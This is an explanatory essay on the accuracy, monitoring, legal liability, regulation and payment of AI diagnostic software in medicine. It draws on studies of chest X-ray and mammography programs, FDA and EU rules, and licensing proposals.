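Diagnostic software can miss disease more often in one group of patients and still be right more often when it clears them. Suppose it reads scans from 1,000 young patients, 100 of them ill, and 1,000 old patients, 600 of them ill. It misses 30% of the ill young patients and 10% of the ill old patients, and clears 90% of the healthy young and 80% of the healthy old. Of the 840 young patients it clears, 30 are ill (3.6%). Of the 380 old patients it clears, 60 are ill (15.8%). The software is three times as likely to miss disease in an ill young patient as in an ill old one, but a hospital that checked only the cleared scans would conclude that it worked best for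 the young. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal for age and sex.

Much of the difference in missed diagnoses between patient groups may come from the training labels, which other software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If physicians overlook a disease more often in some patients, the model learns to do the same. Setting a separate threshold for each group could even out the misses, but this is hard to do for small groups, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups overlap.

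Later models that learn from X-rays and their reports, without disease labels, might have avoided this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero against three radiologists on 666 images. It was about as accurate as the radiologists or more accurate, but had larger gaps between groups in missed disease. On Spanish X-rays, the gap between women and men was more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed that finding.

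CheXzero's internal data also made it possible to predict whether a patient was Black, with an area under the curve of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than chance at identifying patients' race. Yang and colleagues think this could explain the gaps, but it isn't proof, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its diagnoses.

Other software may not have the same problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography program on scans from 115,973 British women and found no systematic differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation. Several of the researchers work for Google. The evidence is weaker for small groups. The study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, and at the average rate about 20 of them would have had cancer. The software's sensitivity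 for this group was 4.8 points below that of the first human reader, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

### A software update in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a breast-screening program, on mammograms that the local service had taken between 2016 and 2019. At the threshold its maker supplied, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women for more tests, while the service had recalled 5%.

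The maker then set a new threshold using local scans, but recalls jumped on four of the mammography machines when their own software was updated, on a different date for each. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, while the first human reader's rate hardly changed. Nobody had altered Mia, so the update must have changed the images in a way that affected the program much more than people. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

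Staff would soon notice if a program flagged a third of all women for recall. They might not notice a drop in recalls, because fewer recalls mean less work and the missed cancers would be found months or years later.

Kelly and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem in 2023, when they ran Google's program at 12 London screening sites without using its results in anyone's care. They had chosen its thresholds using older scans. After about two weeks, the program's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, more than twice the first readers' rates. Adjusting the thresholds lowered the program's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to see.

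Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study by the Aberdeen service, reports that an old coding error ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI.

Clinicians' responses to the software can also hide its errors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient had signs of organ failure. If a false alarm prompts a cautious physician to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy figures cannot reveal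 such false positives. The effect was probably small in the sepsis study, since the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new version was introduced.

### Injury reports and recalls

The February 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports of injuries involving the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi guides surgery rather than diagnosing disease, but proving that it caused harm is as difficult as it is for a diagnostic system.

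In the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI to it in 2021, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. It has since received at least 100. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025, and two patients who had strokes are suing. Acclarent, which sold TruDi, denies their allegations. Its current owner says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

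Nobody has verified the reports behind this increase, and several can describe one incident. They also don't include the number of operations that went well. Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, so if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Even if TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, the error could come from the tracking equipment rather than the AI. To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need injury rates per operation with and without the AI feature, and the system's records from the operations that went wrong.

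Reuters found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of AI devices. Only 115 mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. In at least 16 reports, people claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed those reports and said the device had missed one such event.

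A recall is better evidence of a fault, because the company or the regulator has identified something to correct. Reuters cites research in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for comparable devices. But the fault may not be in the AI, and a software update may fix it without taking the product off sale.

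Injury reports probably also leave out the most typical error of diagnostic software, which is missing a disease. Everyone in the operating theatre can see a punctured artery, but if a patient learns that she has lung cancer a year after software cleared her X-ray, her physician may never connect the two.

### The same error in every hospital

Physicians make different mistakes from one another, which gives patients some protection. A second radiologist will often see a tumour that the first one overlooked, unless it is hard for everyone to see. But if two hospitals run the same version of a program on the same scan, they will normally get the same answer, so going to the second hospital for another opinion is unlikely to reveal a mistake.

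A faulty program can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist whose work gets worse affects only her own patients. The newer Epic sepsis model ran in 731 hospitals in August 2025. If a fault caused two more missed cases a year in each, it would affect 1,462 patients a year, but no single hospital would see anything unusual. Local adjustment makes the copies differ somewhat, so a fault might not affect every hospital equally. Shared software also allows one correction to reach every hospital.

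### When nobody sees the cleared scans

When a radiologist reads every scan, her disagreements with the software can reveal errors, although reviewers sometimes accept its wrong advice. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that hospitals lose this check once software reports normal X-rays on its own.

In the department where software clears 9,415 of 10,000 X-rays and misses ten cases, a drop in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the number of missed cases to 20. The radiologist would receive 575 flagged X-rays instead of 585, and 80 of those patients would have the disease instead of 90. She would be unlikely to notice so small a change, especially if the number of ill patients also varied from year to year.

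Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists reread a random selection of the cleared X-rays. Suppose a hospital rereads 3,000 a year and expects to find a missed abnormality in 0.1% of them, which is three. If the rate doubles, it expects six. But it could also find six by chance. If misses occur independently and $\lambda$ is the expected number, the chance of finding at least $k$ is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

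With $\lambda = 3$ and $k = 6$, this gives 8%. The table shows the result for this rule and two others.

| Scans reread in a year | Investigate at | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in one hospital | 6 misses | 8% | 55% |
| 3,000 in one hospital | 8 misses | 1% | 26% |
| 30,000 across ten hospitals | 45 misses | under 1% | 98% |

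A hospital that investigates at six misses would overlook a doubling almost half the time. Waiting for eight would avoid most false alarms but overlook a doubling much more often. At a minute per scan, rereading 3,000 scans takes 50 hours. One hospital could match the accuracy in the last row by rereading 30,000 scans on its own, but that would take 500 hours, using up all the time saved by clearing them.

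Ten hospitals using the same version of a diagnostic system can share the work of monitoring it. They have to agree on what counts as a miss, and each hospital still needs to check its own results, because a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner could go unnoticed in the combined results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests a shared monitoring service, so far only in simulation.

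### Other checks and their costs

Testing on local patients before use would have revealed Mia's 48% recall rate before it affected anyone. Such testing requires past scans with known outcomes, including enough from people with the disease. The maker received 16,204 local screens to set Mia's threshold, but still needed 35 more cancer cases after the machine update. The corrected thresholds also lowered the share of cancers Mia flagged from 98.3% to 91.4%.

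In silent running, clinicians don't see the software's output, so the software can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. A screening service in South Birmingham ran Mia this way for eight months, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a plan for a six-month silent trial of an emergency risk score in Singapore. During this period, patients get no benefit from the software, and the hospital doesn't learn how staff will respond to it. Silent running is also harder to arrange once the software is in use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the warnings.

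Linking results to later diagnoses can reveal misses that a radiologist rereading the images would also overlook. Kelly and colleagues followed women's records for 39 months after a mammogram to find cancers that appeared later. With a wait that long, the hospital may have replaced the software by the time it has the answer. The hospital also needs access to diagnoses that other hospitals make.

A hospital can decide in advance when to switch the software off. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends thresholds for warnings and for shutdown, a way to return to an earlier version, and an assessment after any change to the scanner or software. Switching the software off is easy only if somebody can take over the work. A hospital that has stopped recruiting radiologists would be under pressure to keep faulty software running, so it should arrange for staff to cover the work before it sets a shutdown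 rule.

### How many hospitals check?

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had tested them locally for bias. The figures come from a 2023 survey in which hospitals answered for themselves, and a hospital could say yes after a single quick test.

Comparable figures are lacking for rereading, linkage to later diagnoses and rules for switching systems off. *FAMOS* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions use AI without a lasting system for monitoring it. Even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, increased its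 focus on monitoring them only recently. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Mayo Clinic's work, found few reports of practical experience elsewhere.

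## Who is responsible for an AI diagnosis, and what do regulators require?

Suppose a woman's chest X-ray shows a small lung cancer but is reported as normal. A year later the cancer has spread. To win compensation, she generally has to prove that somebody treated her carelessly and that the carelessness harmed her.

Harm from a late cancer diagnosis is hard to prove because the cancer might have killed the patient even with an early diagnosis, and courts disagree about such cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and Washington State's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delay had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim because his chance had been below 50% to begin with.

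AI leaves that problem in place and makes it less clear who was careless. American courts do not seem to have decided yet whether a physician was negligent in accepting or rejecting an AI's reading of a scan, so predictions of how they would rule rest on older law and on experiments with mock jurors. The table shows roughly what the woman would have to prove in the United States.

| Claim against | Radiologist agreed with the software | Radiologist overruled the software | No physician looked |
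|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A careful colleague would have seen the cancer | A careful colleague would have heeded the warning | No claim |
| Hospital | It employed the careless radiologist, or chose or checked the software carelessly | It employed the careless radiologist, or gave her too little time | It was careless in letting the software report alone |
| Developer | A defect in the software misled the radiologist | Almost no claim, because the software was right | The software was defective |

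### If the radiologist agreed with the software

The fact that the software also missed the cancer is no defence by itself, because the radiologist had a duty to read the X-ray properly. But it may persuade a jury that the cancer was hard to see. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 on more than 1,300 American adults, who read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

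| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

In the lung cancer case, jurors were no more likely to side with a radiologist when the AI had also missed the cancer than when the radiologist had worked without AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made more difference. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell from half to a third. The fall in the cancer case was smaller and could be due to chance.

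Developers of diagnostic AI are harder to sue. American courts generally expect the maker of a medical device to warn the physician, not the patient, and the physician's own judgement weakens the link between the product and the harm. Federal law also blocks many claims against devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices came through the 510(k) route, where most claims are not blocked. In the nearest precedent, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a software screen for ordering care had contributed to a patient's brain injury after surgery.

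### If the radiologist overruled it

A warning that turns out to be right is powerful evidence for the patient, but it can mislead a jury. In the department that tests 10,000 people, 495 of the software's 585 warnings are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. But jurors hear only about the patient whose warning was correct. Telling them what share of the AI's warnings are false reduced support for the patient from 73% to 49% in the bleed case, but only from 79% to 73% in the cancer case.

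When the radiologist reads the scan also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged the same bleed case, where the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring both readings, but it would pay for a second reading of every flagged scan.

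Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with the AI, because the disagreement will count against them if they are wrong. Patients then go through needless follow-up tests. The experiments are only indirect evidence of this pressure, because participants read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial.

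### If no physician looked

Neither experiment covered a scan read only by software, the case in which a patient could most easily lose a lawsuit against every defendant.

The doctor who ordered the X-ray is probably liable only if something about the patient should have made him doubt a normal report. The hospital could be liable if it didn't test the AI locally or never reread a sample of the scans the AI cleared, but no court has settled how much checking is enough.

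The developer can argue that the software performed as advertised. A program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as intended, so a single miss does not prove a defect. In many states the patient would have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a lower threshold for flagging X-rays, and the developer could reply that this would have sent radiologists many more to read. The patient would also need an expert to examine the software, and American courts have not always treated software as a product.

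The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes product liability claims easier. It expressly covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Developers can also accept responsibility in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, has said it does so and carries malpractice insurance. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues proposed a general rule in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for software with a restricted licence or a high-risk function, and the developer would become liable as the software gained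 autonomy. Making the developer liable puts the cost on the company that can improve the product, but the patient would still have to prove fault unless the law also made the developer pay for errors that were nobody's fault.

### When does software need the FDA's permission?

Diagnostic software normally counts as a medical device in the United States, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

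1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray program is therefore a device whether or not a radiologist checks its output, but an LLM that comments on a physician's typed notes may not be. Any image counts as medical once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A function that estimated a patient's risk of death from a check-in selfie would be a device, but one that used the selfie only to confirm her identity would not.

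Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer several options to be exempt from its device rules. Since January 2026, it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that offers only one option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. An estimate of future heart disease based on weight, smoking and blood tests can now qualify, but a prediction of a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot, because a physician would not have time to check the reasoning.

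The experiments on wrong advice give good reason to doubt the exemption's assumption that a physician who can check a recommendation will do so.

For software that changes after approval, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without applying again. A plan for the mammography program in Aberdeen could have covered new thresholds after a scanner update, but would not have let the company extend the program to another disease.

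LLMs are harder to test, because they accept any question and can give different answers to the same one. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the risk grade would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would first test the software's knowledge, safety and communication, much as examiners test clinicians. They would then confirm the results with evidence ranging from old patient records to a randomised trial.

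The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would bring useful products to patients sooner. But many hospitals monitor their software poorly, and injury reports rarely capture missed diagnoses, so I want the FDA to require monitoring before relying on it.

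None of this is binding yet. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency plans formal guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The FDA has given a breakthrough designation to two programs, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

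### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the EU, diagnostic software must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. Most of it needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Software that needs this approval is also high-risk under the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, so its maker must meet further rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

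The AI Act's rule on human oversight requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to competent people, but a physician does not have to approve every result. A radiologist who audits a sample of cleared X-rays might satisfy the rule. However, the amount of oversight has to match the risk, and no court has decided how much a program like ChestLink needs.

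The GDPR may restrict such programs more. It generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and it allows few exceptions when the decision uses health data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, a program's report of a normal result could be one too if it ends a patient's investigation, but this is also untested.

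The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed them from 2 August 2027. The 2 December 2027 date in many summaries applies to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that a model lawfully on sale by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new rules unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still buy such a model in 2030. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off major improvements.

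Device makers wanted the AI Act's requirements to apply only through medical device law. The European Parliament proposed this, but the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the change only for machinery. It requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where the AI Act's duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise the device rules would go further by making those rules the main framework.

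### Britain's plans and China's ban

Britain has plans for regulating AI in healthcare but has not changed its law. An independent commission set up by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA accepted all of them on 6 October, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

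The main change would be to monitor a product throughout its use instead of checking it once. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) lists change plans like the FDA's and staged authorisation, in which hospitals use a product in controlled settings while its maker collects more evidence. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* compares supervised trials of new software to the "L plate" that learner drivers display in Britain. It also reports proposals to penalise developers whose products fall short and to tell patients when AI is involved in their care.

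The plans do less for the woman with the missed cancer. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a recommendation that manufacturers and hospitals divide their responsibilities by contract. That would settle which of them pays, but would not help her prove that either was at fault. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so they may be more critical than other people.

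China regulates online care more strictly. National rules from 2022 prohibit AI software from replacing a physician in online consultations and ban automatically generated prescriptions. A prescription renewal service like Utah's would therefore be illegal there once it stopped using physicians. The rules do not specifically cover hospital scans.

### Laws that require a physician, and bills that would not

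The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Congress would probably have to change the law before Mitchell Katz could carry out his plan to let software clear mammograms, even if New York State permitted it.

Several states have added their own requirements. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it produces and tell patients they use it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process requests but allows only a physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The act would not have settled the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, because that dispute involves Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs.

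California's law lets software approve care by itself but not deny it. Applied to X-rays, the same principle would let software send a patient for more tests but require a physician to declare the patient healthy. ChestLink instead reports healthy X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. This saves radiologists more time, but no physician checks for disease the software missed.

The Healthy Technology Act, which David Schweikert introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The bill went to committee and appears not to have moved since. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

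The *Clinical AI Services Act* would have states license autonomous software as a new type of healthcare provider. It is a model bill that ALEC, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, wrote for states to copy, and it is not law. The bill would also separate clinical services from medical devices, but a state cannot remove a product from the FDA's authority by calling it a service. A company licensed under such a law might therefore still need federal authorisation.

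### Licensing software like a physician

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal licence in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026 for AI agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how soon software should work alone, but both think the present rules are unsuitable for software that does.

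Bergman explained the process to Penn LDI using a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians:

1. The software takes the three-part American medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist examinations. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a new physician does in residency, and human clinicians review a set number of its cases.
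3. It receives a licence for specific tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. It needs a new licence every year or two, and monitoring continues in between.

Widening the software's scope, for example to prescribing, would presumably require new evidence from supervised use. A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would run the system, and developers' fees would pay for it. The office's decisions on competence would bind the states, which would still control supervision and enforcement. The clinic would have to test the software on its own patients and refer cases outside the software's scope.

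The examination is the weakest part of the plan. Language models already do very well on written medical questions, so the examination would exclude few of them. A high score is also better evidence of competence in a person than in a model, because a graduate who passes has usually also examined hundreds of patients.

Supervised practice is a better test, but it would have to be much longer than a person's. If reviewers find no serious error in $n$ cases, the true rate could still be as high as about

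$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a physician who sees 3,000 patients a year might make three serious errors in that time, while software that assesses a million patients might make a thousand. Developers could collect more cases by supervising the software in many clinics at once, but this would take a great deal of physicians' time, which the rural clinic lacks.

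Someone also has to hold the licence. The threat of losing a licence deters physicians because they would lose their livelihood, but it can't deter software, so the penalty has to fall on a company. Several companies may be involved, with one building the language model and another adapting it for medicine. An editorial on the earlier proposal by Bressman and colleagues, reprinted in part in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two difficulties: defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. Updates are a further difficulty, because if the developer replaces the language model three months after the examination, the office has to decide whether the licence still applies.

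Supporters can fairly reply that device approval has most of the same problems and that a renewable licence at least requires periodic review. The FDA's discussion paper uses the idea of testing competence without creating a new office. This approach may be easier to achieve because it does not need an act of Congress.

### Who pays when there is no clinician?

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) states that American reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. This is mostly true of a consultation but not of every test. Since 2021, clinics have had a billing code for automated analysis of retinal photographs, which Medicare pays for even though no physician interprets the images. The clinic sends the bill, and the software is part of a test it provides.

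An AI that takes a history and chooses a treatment has no such route. Medicare pays for professional services only from the kinds of practitioner listed in the law, and software is not listed. The AMA's "autonomous" label for billing codes does not change that. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which argues for the model bill, claims that developers must therefore charge patients directly or sell their software to existing providers as an aid. Direct payment excludes people who cannot afford it, though at Doctronic's price of $4 per renewal, they may be fewer than the institute implies. The model bill would have states pay licensed software providers.

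Paying for AI care could also increase total costs. Suppose 1,000 people each see a physician once a year for $100, which costs their insurer $100,000. If software replaces those visits at $20 each, the insurer saves $80,000. But people may use a service more when it is always available, and at six visits each the insurer would pay $120,000 before any extra tests. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) describes a forecast by PitchBook, an investment research company, that AI will add a cumulative $5.9 trillion to American medical costs by the late 2030s by leading to more diagnoses and care. A figure that far ahead is little more than a guess, but it is plausible that AI would raise costs in this way.

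Insurers could avoid paying for volume by paying for results. In July 2026 Medicare began testing this in a programme called ACCESS, which pays organisations for outcomes such as better-controlled blood pressure in patients with chronic diseases. The organisations can use software for much of the work, and their payment doesn't depend on clinicians' time, but each must have a physician in charge as clinical director. Paying for results works better for conditions that a clinic can measure every month than for cancer screening, where a missed case may not show up until years after the insurer has paid.
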